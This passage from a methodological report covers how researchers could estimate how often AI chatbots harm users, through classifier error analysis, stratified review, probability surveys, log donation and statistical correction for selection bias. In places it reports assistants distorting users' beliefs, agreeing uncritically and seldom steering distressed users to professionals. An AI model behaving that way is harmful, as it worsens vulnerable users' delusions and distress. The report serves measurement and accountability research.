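Sharma and colleagues checked how well the classifier detected signs that distortion had taken hold, using a handful of real examples from rated conversations. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious mistakes when they searched the larger collection of rated conversations. This argument is weaker than it looks, because true cases seem to be far more common in rated conversations than in ordinary ones. A hypothetical classifier might catch 80% of true cases and wrongly flag 1 in 5,000 other conversations. If 1% of rated conversations are true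 cases, 98% of its flags there will be correct. If 0.035% of ordinary conversations are true cases, it will flag 0.048% of ordinary conversations, the same as the published figure, but only 58% of those flags will be correct.

#### When one message can flag a user

False alarms inflate rates per user even more than rates per message if one flagged message is enough to count someone for the week. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 25 messages per user per week. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 35,000 would then flag about 0.07% of healthy users every week. That would account for OpenAI's entire figure for psychosis and mania, but add only 0.003 percentage points to the message rate of 0.01%. This example shows how accurate the classifier would need to be. It isn't evidence that OpenAI's figure is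 wrong, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it gets from messages to users.

These errors would fall mostly on heavy users. Someone who sends 500 messages a week gives the classifier 20 times as many chances to make a mistake as the average user. Heavy use would then appear to be correlated with psychosis even if the two were unrelated.

### What social media companies do about rare violations

A company can have people read some of the conversations instead of relying on the classifier's count. In the million-conversation example, reviewers who read 400 of the 660 flagged conversations would find that about 24% were true cases, plus or minus four percentage points. True cases among the flagged conversations would then make up about 0.013% to 0.019% of the whole sample, a far narrower range than the Rogan–Gladen correction gives for the same effort.

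That still leaves the 40 cases the classifier missed, which are scattered among more than 999,000 conversations. Social media companies have a similar problem, since hardly any posts break their rules, and they use stratified sampling to deal with it. They divide content by how risky it looks, review a larger share of the content that looks riskier, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The table applies this method to the same example, with invented review results.

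| Classifier score | Conversations | Number read | Real cases found | Estimated total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 160 |
| Middle | 19,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 38 |
| Low | 980,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 82 | 198 |

Reviewers read half of the high group, so each real case they found there counts as two, and each one in the middle group counts as 19. The weighted estimate is 198 cases per million, close to the true 200. Without the weights, 82 cases in 4,000 conversations would give a rate of 2%, a hundred times the true rate. A simple random sample of 4,000 would probably have contained one case or none.

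The estimate is weakest in the low group, where each conversation read represents 392 others. Finding a single case there would triple the estimate, and even if none of the 2,500 conversations read is a case, the group could still contain more than 1,000. Stratified sampling works well only if the classifier rarely gives a real case a low score, and a conversation in which the user calmly describes a delusion as a physics project might score low.

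Since 2018, Facebook has published a prevalence metric, which estimates the share of all views that went to content that broke its rules. The estimate is based on human review of a sample that over-represents content likely to break the rules. For hate speech, it was 0.10% to 0.11% in the third quarter of 2020. For some rarer violations, Facebook has given only an upper limit, such as 0.05% of views, because it found too few in the sample for a precise estimate. YouTube's equivalent, the violative view rate, was 0.16% to 0.18% in the last quarter of 2020.

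Both companies count views because a post that a million people see can do more damage than one that nobody sees. A private conversation usually has an audience of one, so the closest equivalent is to sample messages, which gives long conversations more weight. This works for estimating how much bad content an assistant produces. To estimate how many people are affected, it would be better to sample users and examine all of each person's conversations from the week.

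Facebook and YouTube measure violations of their own rules, so a stricter rule can raise the rate even if the content stays the same. OpenAI's estimates similarly depend on its taxonomies, which are its written definitions of each problem. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines these taxonomies.

Facebook also paid the accounting firm EY to examine its metrics for the last quarter of 2021, and EY concluded that the company had calculated them fairly. An audit like this can catch bad arithmetic and missing data, but the auditors use the company's definition of a violation.

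### What a random sample still misses

Even a perfect classifier can find cases only in the conversations it is given. As in its earlier forecasting study, OpenAI based its GPT-5.6 forecasts only on users who let it use their data, and it left out conversations that include images or other media. Anthropic sampled only consumer conversations on Claude.ai, so its results don't cover companion apps or other products that outside developers have built on Claude.

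Survivorship bias can also distort a weekly count. If 1,000 users of an assistant become deluded every week and each keeps using it for eight weeks, about 8,000 deluded users will be present in any given week. If another assistant deludes users at the same rate, but so severely that they are in hospital after four weeks, only about 4,000 will be present, and the more dangerous assistant will appear to be twice as safe.

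These estimates also leave out harm that happens outside the conversation. When researchers study each conversation in isolation, they can't connect a strange exchange in March with the same user's crisis in June.

#### The background rate

Many people who show signs of distress would be ill even if chatbots didn't exist. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia. At that rate, 800 million users would include about 2.7 million people with schizophrenia, not counting people with bipolar disorder or other causes of psychosis. If about a fifth of those 2.7 million showed signs of their illness in their messages in a given week, they would account for OpenAI's figure of 560,000 even if ChatGPT had harmed no one.

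That doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless. Nobody knows how many people with schizophrenia use it or how often they reveal their symptoms. The weekly rate of 0.07% is consistent with ChatGPT having harmed 28,000 people, if 5% of the 560,000 would have been well without it, or 280,000, if half would have been.

Suicidal thoughts are common too. In 2024, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide, according to National Alliance on Mental Illness figures quoted by Platformer. OpenAI's 0.15% covers users of many ages in one week, and includes only those who showed explicit signs of planning or intent. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15% to 7.8%, depending on how often the same people are counted in different weeks. Neither end of that range shows whether ChatGPT users are more suicidal than other people.

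A/B tests could separate some of the harm from this background, because people with existing illnesses would be divided about equally between the two groups. A difference in later signs of psychosis would then come from the model. Detecting a drop from 0.07% to 0.056% of users in a week would take about 500,000 people in each group. Together, the two groups would be large for an academic study but would include only about one in 800 ChatGPT users. The tests OpenAI reported for GPT-5.1 measured bad replies, not how users fared. Because everyone in an A/B test uses ChatGPT, it can show that one version is worse than another but not whether people would be better off without either.

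### Whether to trust the companies' figures

The main argument for using these figures is that nobody else can produce them. The companies have also published results that reflect badly on them. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure even though it must have known that newspapers would turn it into more than a million people, and it reported that GPT-5.1 Instant might have become worse on emotional reliance. Anthropic disclosed that users tend to give above-average ratings to conversations that might distort their beliefs.

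The first objection to these estimates is that companies control what to measure and when to publish. OpenAI gave its weekly user rates in an announcement whose subtitle claims a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of its standards, as Raicu points out while discussing how companies choose what to disclose. The announcement doesn't give the original rate of those responses, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of sensitive conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who reviewed the responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

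Companies also make honest mistakes that outsiders can catch. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers left out about half of its US users. An Italian academic had noticed that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published.

It is reasonable to believe that the order of magnitude is roughly right, since a company would struggle to hide the difference between harming 1 in 1,000 users and harming 1 in 10. But the published evidence can't distinguish 0.07% from 0.02% or support a claim that one company's assistant is twice as safe as another's.

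#### Testing from outside

Outsiders can measure part of a detection system's performance without seeing real users' data by creating accounts and sending messages the system should catch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes such a test from October 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parents' accounts received no alerts.

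If all 13 such accounts fail to trigger an alert, the system's true detection rate for accounts like them is probably below about 21%. OpenAI disputes the test. It told Reuters that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. 凤凰网 reports that Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the institute, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. Accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations eventually produced notifications.

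The system that alerts parents may not be the one that produced the 0.07% figure, and it may use a higher threshold to avoid frightening families. But an auditor could test prevalence classifiers the same way, by slipping a few hundred realistic test conversations into the traffic that a company samples and counting how many the classifier finds. This would measure sensitivity, but measuring specificity would still require somebody to read many ordinary conversations.

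Staffing is a smaller obstacle to that than it might seem. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages they are supposed to examine. Reviewers have to get to all of those messages quickly to protect individual users, but they can take weeks to estimate a rate and need only a few thousand conversations, as long as the company chooses them properly.

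#### Access through laws and courts

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Researchers can request data only from services that the European Commission has designated, and assistants fit the categories awkwardly because legislators had in mind services that search the web or distribute users' posts. If ChatGPT were treated as a search engine, researchers might get data about its web searches, but their access to private conversations about someone's marriage or delusions could still be disputed. The United States has no general equivalent.

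American courts can order disclosure in individual cases. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the California mental health lawsuits had been coordinated, which lets one judge rule on requests for internal records. The most useful records for estimating harm would be the classifier's error rates and the number of users at risk, rather than more transcripts from the plaintiffs.

In the copyright suit that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. If 0.02% of the conversations involved a particular harm, the sample would contain about 4,000 examples. But the conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, before the mid-2025 cluster of reported delusions.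 A protective order also limits their use to the lawsuit, so public health researchers can't search them for people in crisis.

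## Population surveys and recruited log donation

Researchers who can't get a company's records can sample people instead of conversations. They can ask those people about harm, or pay them to hand over their chat histories. Either way, the researchers decide whom to approach, so they know how many people they asked and how many refused.

### What a probability sample supplies

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random (The Next Web, 2026). In February 2026, it surveyed 5,119 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026), so each respondent represented about 53,000 of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. If 51 had reported harm, the estimate would have been 1% of adults, or 2.7 million people. A support group can't do this calculation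 with the accounts it receives, because it doesn't know how likely a harmed user was to write in.

Many people refuse surveys, so researchers have to weight the answers of those who respond. Being harmed by a chatbot probably has little effect on whether someone refuses a general survey about technology, but it is the reason people answer a call for those harmed by chatbots.

A probability sample also measures exposure. According to Pew Research Center, about half of US adults use chatbots, 10% use them for emotional support, and 4% use them for companionship. Less careful samples give much higher figures. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites estimates of 24% to 47% for adults in general. The questions differed, but people who sign up for online studies probably also use chatbots more than most.

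### Surveys that ask about harm

Researchers have mostly used the best samples to measure use. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* drew on two random household panels and asked people aged 12 to 21 whether a chatbot's advice had helped, but not whether it had hurt. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 randomly recruited adults about harm, and 39% answered that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said the opposite (figures from Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). That question measures chatbots' reputation, since people who have never used one can answer it.

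A few surveys with weaker samples have asked people about their own experience. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over. The charity calls the sample nationally representative but doesn't explain how the polling firm, Censuswide, recruited it. The US firm Verasight, which recruits partly at random and partly through online targeting, ran two small polls on May 11, 2026: *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* and *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection*. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

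| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK residents who had used a chatbot for mental health (about 740) | It triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis | 11% |
| The same | It triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 9% |
| US adults (496) | Chatbots made their loneliness slightly or much worse | 5% |
| US adults (504) | Chatbots made their sense of social connection slightly or much worse | 16% |
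| US chatbot users aged 18 to 25 (846) | They had discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI | 8% |

In the British poll, about 80 people, or 4% of everyone polled, said that chatbots had caused or worsened psychotic symptoms. That is about 12 times the share of people who have schizophrenia, which is about 1 in 300. Brief psychotic symptoms are much more common than schizophrenia, but 4% is still hard to believe. The poll's other harms, such as receiving harmful information about suicide, also came out at 9% to 11%. The same people may have chosen every harm on the list, either because the harms occur together or because they choose every option they are given.

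The wording of Verasight's two polls strongly affected the results. Three times as many people blamed chatbots for a weaker sense of social connection as for loneliness, although the two sound similar. In the loneliness poll, 40% said they had never used a chatbot, compared with 26% in the other poll, a gap too large to be chance. Some people may have chosen "never" to avoid a question about being lonely. Only about seven people gave the most serious answer, that chatbots had made loneliness much worse.

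Buck and Maheux asked about specific beliefs, so their respondents didn't have to recognise a symptom or decide what had caused it. However, reasonable people can agree with some of the statements. Someone who learned about a declassified spying programme from ChatGPT might well report discovering a hidden truth. Nearly a fifth of the users agreed that AI is fundamentally an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which may be a political opinion rather than a delusion. Buck and Maheux state that their data don't show whether these interactions lead to harm or benefit.

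### Too few real cases

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 2,000 of its users, and a survey reaches 5,000 users. The expected number of cases is 2.5. Even if everyone answers truthfully, the survey has an 8% chance (e^−2.5) of finding no cases. If it finds three, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 8,100 to 1 in 570, a fourteenfold range.

A survey of 5,000 adults would do worse, because only about half of them use chatbots. If 0.05% of users are harmed, as in this example, the survey would include 1.25 cases on average and none 29% of the time. Estimating the rate to within 20% either way takes about 100 cases, which means surveying about 400,000 adults. Pew's survey of 5,119 people had a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, which is excellent for a question that splits the public in half but is far larger than the harm rate in this example.

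### False cases from careless answers

Suppose 1% of the 5,000 users, or 50 people, answer carelessly or as a joke. If half of them claim to have been harmed, the survey data would include 25 false cases and 2.5 real ones, and the estimated rate would be 0.55%, 11 times the true rate of 0.05%. If all 50 claim harm, false cases would outnumber real ones by 20 to 1.

The example understates the problem for surveys that anyone can join online. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew experiment with 11,114 respondents from such surveys. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 8% to have served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 6% to use a social network that Pew had invented. In all, 18% failed at least one of four trap questions. If the British poll had similar respondents, false answers could account for all of its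 4%.

An earlier study by Pew Research Center found that bogus respondents tend to choose positive answers, perhaps in the hope of qualifying for more paid surveys. They therefore inflate estimates more consistently than random answers would. They also distort results for young people, the group many people worry about most with chatbots. In one online Pew survey, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Mercer suspects that many insincere respondents only pretend to be young.

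Mercer calls randomly recruited panels "generally immune" to bogus respondents, which is true enough for an election poll but probably not for a harm that affects 1 in 2,000 people. In a 2023 Pew comparison that Mercer cites, between 1% and 2% of people in random panels said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics, compared with 8% in online opt-in samples. Hardly any truthful person would say yes that often. Even 1% is 20 times the rate of the harm in the example.

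Screening can remove bogus respondents, but some methods also remove genuine ones. In Mercer's experiment, removing people who failed a trap question cut the share who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 1%. A commercial screening service did almost as well but flagged nearly half of the respondents. Matching names and addresses to voter records raised the share to 12%, because most people who refused to give their names were genuine. A harm survey that asked for names would also lose people who are ashamed of what happened.

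Survey respondents may also have a chatbot write some of their answers. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records of paid studies and found that ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions. In over half of those, it supplied an opinion or another personal answer. This is a small problem for most research, but 1% is far higher than the rate at which AI assistants harm users.

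The most practical remedy is to interview everyone who reports harm. In the example with 25 false cases, that means only 27 or 28 interviews. An interviewer could ask what happened, when, and whether the person still has the conversation. Interviews would remove most false cases, but they wouldn't find harmed people who had answered no.

### What respondents forget, hide or don't recognise

A list experiment can reduce the effect of shame on survey answers. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups, then show one group a list of harmless statements and the other the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

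Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers about whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, using a list experiment for 1,996 of them and a direct question for the other 504. The list experiment gave 14.2% and the direct question 11.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But chat histories from 408 workers showed that 68.4% of them had used AI this way. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, as did about 63% of the people surveyed. If the weekly users in the survey were like the 408, and nobody else surveyed had ever used AI this way, the true share would be about 43%, at least three times what either method found.

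Some of the gap may come from misclassified histories. The model that classified them disagreed with a human on 12 of 100 submissions, and one wrong flag is enough to count someone as having used AI. But forgetting probably explains a good part of the gap, since hiding the answers made little difference. People would remember a breakdown better than a quick question to ChatGPT, but they could easily forget a gradual change, such as seeing friends less over several months.

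List experiments are also too imprecise to measure rare harms. With almost 2,000 people, the margin of error was about 4.5 percentage points, 90 times the harm rate in the example.

No survey wording can fully solve the problem of lost insight, which appeared in 40.5% of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Researchers could ask about changes that people notice but don't regard as symptoms, such as sleeping less or leaving a job to work on a discovery. They could also interview someone else in the household.

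### How researchers recruit people to donate logs

Chat logs don't depend on users' memories. Researchers who study social media have developed a method of collecting logs called data donation. They invite people from a known sample, rather than appealing for people who were harmed, to request a copy of their data from the service and share it with the researchers. European law gives people a right to such a copy, and most large platforms now offer one worldwide.

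Software can filter donated data before it leaves the participant's computer. *From Surveys to Digital Traces* (Mulder, 2026) describes two approaches used in the Netherlands. Researchers can extract only the items they need, such as step counts, or take everything except identifying details. Extracting only selected items protects privacy better but suits chat logs poorly, because the evidence of harm is in the text. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, took the second approach with paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their software removed names and contact details on the participant's device, and they don't publish the conversations, since life events alone can identify someone.

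That project gathered 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users, according to *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which analyzes them. Recruitment can thus reach places that calls for victims to come forward miss. More than two-thirds of the harm reports that Morrin and colleagues studied came from North America.

### Who drops out

Recruiters can count the people lost at each step. The table covers two donation projects in the LISS panel (a Dutch probability sample) and the ChatGPT histories used by Sehgal and colleagues. The figures for activity data come from *Data donation as a method to measure physical activity in older adults*.

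| Step | WhatsApp group chats | Phone activity data, people over 50 | ChatGPT histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey (for ChatGPT, and were eligible) | 3,598 | 2,086 | 2,884 |
| Agreed to donate | 929 (26%) | 606 (29%) | Not reported |
| Donated | 492 (14%) | 256 (12%) | 767 (27%) |

Only 10% of the 4,800 people invited to the WhatsApp project donated their data. The ChatGPT project had a higher donation rate, but its participants were weekly users who had taken part in paid online studies before.

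Many people agree to donate their data and then don't. Keusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do you have two minutes to talk about your data*, asked over 900 German Facebook users for their data. About 80% were willing, but only around a third succeeded. Mulder blames the number of steps involved. These failures can bias estimates of harm, because somebody who is severely depressed or psychotic will probably find it harder than most to request, download and upload a file. If failing to finish were unrelated to harm, it would only make the sample smaller.

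*What do people do online?* reports that payment seems to raise participation. Karnam and colleagues paid people $5 for their ChatGPT conversations on top of $2 for a survey. *Anything you would like to share* suggests that a field lab with staff to help with the steps may also reduce drop-out. In the Dutch panel, 40% to 60% of past donors donated again in a later study, compared with 6% to 10% of people who hadn't donated before. In Keusch and colleagues' experiment, the framing of the request made no difference, but people who trusted researchers were more likely to donate.

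Participants who don't donate their chat logs can bias a harm rate in either direction. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, users with higher well-being were less likely to donate, which would make harm look more common. But the most intensive users were also less likely to donate, which would hide any harm from heavy use. Participants could also delete sensitive passages before donating, and the most harmful conversations may be the ones they would delete.

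Asking users for their complete chat history gives them less choice over which conversations researchers see, though it still misses anything they have already deleted. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) instead began with 553 conversations that users of companion chatbots had chosen to share, and kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity.

#### Measuring the selection ratio

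Researchers can measure selection directly if they ask everyone about harm before asking for logs. Suppose 2,000 users take a survey and 40 report harm. Eight of the 40 (20%) then donate their logs, as do 490 of the other 1,960 (25%). The selection ratio, r, is 20/25, or 0.8. Harmed users make up 1.6% of the donors, and applying the selection formula gives the correct 2%. Nobody can do this for a public appeal, because there is no record of the people who ignored it.

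This r applies only to harm that people report in the survey. Users who don't realise they are deluded may donate their logs at a different rate, and the survey wrongly counts them as unharmed.

### What recruited logs show about distress

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) linked 187,093 conversations from 766 people to their answers on a standard questionnaire about depression symptoms in the previous two weeks. About a quarter of the participants (195) scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate symptoms.

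| Share of conversations | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Involving loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Seeking support (subset weighted towards health) | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| ChatGPT suggested a professional (health conversations) | 16.0% | 16.9% |

People with more symptoms sought support about twice as often, but ChatGPT was hardly more likely to direct them to a professional. It also agreed with them slightly more uncritically, though this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for topic, model and other factors. These findings are signs of distress and possible failures by the assistant, but they don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone more depressed. For example, people may use it at night because they already can't sleep.

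The study also tested whether language in the logs could identify people with depressive symptoms. Of the people the best model flagged, 34% had a score of 10 or more, compared with 25% of all participants, so the model was only slightly better than flagging people at random. Researchers therefore can't use a classifier in place of the questionnaire to count depressed users.

Among 766 people, a harm that affects 1 in 2,000 users would produce 0.4 expected cases. The donated histories are more promising for estimating rates per conversation. If severe distortion of beliefs were as common in them as in the Claude conversations Anthropic studied (0.076%), they would contain about 142 examples. Researchers could run Anthropic's published classification prompts on the donated ChatGPT histories and read every flagged conversation. This would check the companies' figures without needing any company's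 permission, but researchers would have to allow for a few users accounting for many of the examples.

### Linking surveys, logs and health records

A user who has become deluded may report no problems in a survey. Their chat log could show the delusion, and a hospital record six months later could show an admission for psychosis. Another user might report serious harm as a joke, with nothing in the log or the medical record to support it. Linking survey answers, chat logs and medical records for the same people would catch both errors.

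The sources also correct for one another's selection bias. A random sample includes people who have never used a chatbot, who serve as a comparison group, and people who would never contact a journalist or a support group. Logs record what the assistant wrote and when. Health records continue after somebody stops using the service or answering surveys, so they can show deaths and hospital stays that a count of active users misses.

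The Dutch LISS panel already has most of what is needed to combine a population survey with donated chatbot logs. Its members come from a probability sample and answer surveys every month, and researchers can link their answers to national statistical registers. The panel has also collected donated data, though its first two donation projects concerned WhatsApp and physical activity rather than chatbots.

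However, the panel is too small to study rare harms. If all of its roughly 7,500 members used chatbots and 1 in 2,000 came to serious harm each year, that would be about four people a year, and probably at most one of them would donate a log. A study of psychosis would need a national sample, or several countries working together. A panel of this size could still study common outcomes such as loneliness, poor sleep or mild depression.

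### Cohorts and randomised trials

Even perfectly linked records don't show what would have happened to users without the chatbot. Cohort studies get closer by measuring the same people's use and health more than once. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Using the chatbot for companionship predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people.

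Only 439 people (37%) completed the second survey. If those who did badly were less likely to return, the study missed much of the harm it set out to measure. The researchers also recorded 108 returning participants who no longer used chatbots as having zero use. If some had quit because a chatbot made them miserable, their low well-being would make not using one look worse. The results were similar among the 331 who continued, so the quitters don't seem to explain the finding. But a third factor, such as a divorce, could lead people both to seek company from a chatbot and to feel worse.

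A randomised trial removes that problem by assigning people at random to use a chatbot or not. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes such a trial of Flourish, a wellness app for students. The researchers compared everyone assigned to the app with everyone assigned to the control group, so students who stopped using the app still counted in the comparison. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students assigned to Flourish. A purpose-built app may well be safer than a general chatbot, so the result provides little evidence about ChatGPT.

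Trials are also too small to measure rare harms. A trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Trials also estimate the net effect. If a chatbot causes a crisis for 30 people and prevents one for 30 others, the two groups will have the same number of crises, even though the chatbot harmed 30 people.

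To estimate how many people a chatbot harms on balance, researchers have to multiply its effect by the number of people exposed. Suppose a study finds that using chatbots for companionship raises the yearly risk of some illness from 5 to 7.5 per 10,000 people. Pew's figure of 4% implies about 10.8 million such users among US adults, so the extra risk of 2.5 per 10,000 would mean 2,700 additional cases a year. If the study's uncertainty ranged from a 10% lower risk to a risk 2.5 times as high, the result could be anywhere from 540 fewer cases to 8,100 more. The calculation also assumes that the people in the study resemble the 10.8 million, but a cohort of Character.AI users may not resemble people who turn to ChatGPT for company.

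## Statistical methods for correcting a selected sample

Researchers usually have to work with existing data, which are rarely a random sample. Several statistical methods can estimate a population rate from such data, each using outside information or an assumption to account for the missing people. Many of the usual assumptions fail for chatbot harm because the harm itself affects who comes forward.

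### Weighting

Weighting makes each person in a sample stand for similar people outside it. If 1 in 200 heavy users donates a log, each of those donors counts as 200 people. Inverse probability weighting estimates the harm rate as

p = Σ(yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if donor i came to harm and 0 if not, and πᵢ is that donor's probability of donating.

Suppose a service has a billion users, and 10% of them are heavy users. One in 1,000 heavy users is harmed, compared with 1 in 100,000 other users, so the true rate is about 0.011%. In the table, 1 in 200 heavy users and 1 in 1,000 other users donate a log, whether or not they were harmed.

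| | Users | Harmed users | Donors | Harmed donors | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 million | 100,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Other users | 900 million | 9,000 | 900,000 | 9 | 1,000 |

Of the 1.4 million donors, 509 are harmed users. That is 0.036%, more than three times the true rate. Weighting 500 of them by 200 and the other 9 by 1,000 gives 109,000 harmed users out of a billion, which is the true number.

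This works because donation depends only on how heavily people use the service. If harmed users in each group were instead 100 times as likely to donate as unharmed users, they would make up 9.1% of the donors who are heavy users and 0.1% of the other donors. The weighted estimate would then be 10% × 9.1% + 90% × 0.1%, or about 1.0%, which is 92 times the true rate. The unweighted estimate would be 3.5%, so an analyst who saw it fall to 1.0% after weighting might well conclude that the weights had corrected the bias.

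Weighting is sufficient only if the missing data are "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who take part and those who don't have the same rate of harm. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* warns that researchers can't verify this assumption from the data. Its example is people who suspect they have HIV and refuse a test because they fear the stigma. Shame could similarly keep harmed chatbot users from taking part in a study, while a public appeal for victims would attract them.

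Researchers can compare participants with refusers on characteristics recorded for both. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) estimates each researcher's probability of answering a survey, separately for each field, and uses it to weight the answers, limiting the largest weights so that a few unusual people don't dominate. Weighting hardly changed the main results. Sehgal and colleagues made a simpler check. Of 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories, 425 later donated their records of paid studies, and those who refused used ChatGPT about as much per day as those who agreed. Such checks make bias from the recorded characteristics less likely, but they can't rule out a difference in harm between participants and refusers who use ChatGPT equally often.

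Post-stratification needs the size of each group in the population instead of each person's probability of donating:

p = Σ (N_g / N) × p_g

Here N_g is the number of users in group g and p_g is the harm rate among donors from that group. The 1.0% above comes from this formula. A company knows how many heavy users it has, but outsiders have to estimate group sizes from surveys.

Splitting users by age, country and amount of use soon leaves some groups with few donors. Multilevel regression with post-stratification pulls the rates of small groups towards the average before applying the formula. For example, one harmed donor in a group of 20 gives a rate of 5%, even if the rate among all donors is 0.1%. A model that gives the overall rate as much weight as 980 extra donors would estimate (1 + 0.98) / (20 + 980), or about 0.2%. This makes the estimates less erratic but leaves the selection bias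 in place, since the overall rate comes from the same donors.

Weights from one service may not suit another. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a comparison of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in which the rate of data donation and the predictors of donation differed between platforms.

Weighting is most useful when selection depends mainly on something in the records. WildChat contains a larger share of programming and creative writing than ChatGPT's own traffic, so anyone who knew the mix of topics in that traffic could reweight WildChat to match it. This would not correct for any differences between the people who discuss a given topic on the two services.

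### Meng's identity for the error of a large sample

Meng derived an exact formula for the error of any sample average. For a harm rate, it is

sample rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where f is the share of the population in the sample and σ = √(p(1 − p)) measures how much harm varies between people. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between coming to harm and being in the sample.

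The derivation assigns two numbers to each person in the population. R is 1 if they are in the sample and 0 if not, and G is 1 if they came to harm and 0 if not. The sample rate is the average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is f, the fraction of the population in the sample. Subtracting the true rate, the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, where ρ is the correlation between R and G and σ is the standard deviation of G, so the error in the sample rate is ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ. The formula requires only that the records of harm are correct.

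Suppose a researcher has a million logs from a service with a billion users, the true harm rate is 0.1%, and the correlation ρ between being logged and being harmed is 0.005. Then the sampled fraction f is 0.001, and the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.0316, or about 0.5 percentage points. The rate in the logs is therefore 0.6%, six times the true rate. The usual 95% confidence interval, about 0.585% to 0.615%, is narrow and excludes the true rate. Meng's formula for effective sample size, f / ((1 − f)ρ²), gives 40, so the million logs are as accurate as a random sample of 40 people.

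Even a correlation of 0.005 corresponds here to a selection ratio of about 6. Random sampling typically keeps the correlation to around 1/√N, or 0.00003 for a billion users.

Researchers can't estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has the same value of R. When an outside source gives the true rate, they can calculate ρ, as *Big data, big problems* (2021) explains for the US vaccination surveys. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* does this for India, using the official vaccination records. A survey run through Facebook, with a median sample of 25,000, was off by an average of 37 percentage points, while a designed survey with about 2,700 respondents was off by 14.

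Meng suggests using the correlation found in one election, ρ, to judge polls in the next. Doing the same for chatbot harms would be risky, even if a company published the true rate of one harm, because ρ depends on how common the harm is. With the same million logs and a selection ratio of 6, ρ is 0.005 for a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 users but only 0.0016 for one that affects 1 in 10,000. The selection ratio is the better number to carry over from one harm to another.

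The rarity of harm also limits how negative ρ can be. In the example, ρ can't go below −0.001, the value at which the sample contains no harmed users. Meng's identity is therefore more useful for showing how far off an estimate from a large sample can be than for correcting the estimate. A company could calculate ρ for its own user ratings because it also has the full traffic, but it would then already know the harm rate it wanted to estimate.

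### Selection models

The economist James Heckman developed a method for cases in which unrecorded factors affect both who takes part and the outcome. It uses two equations:

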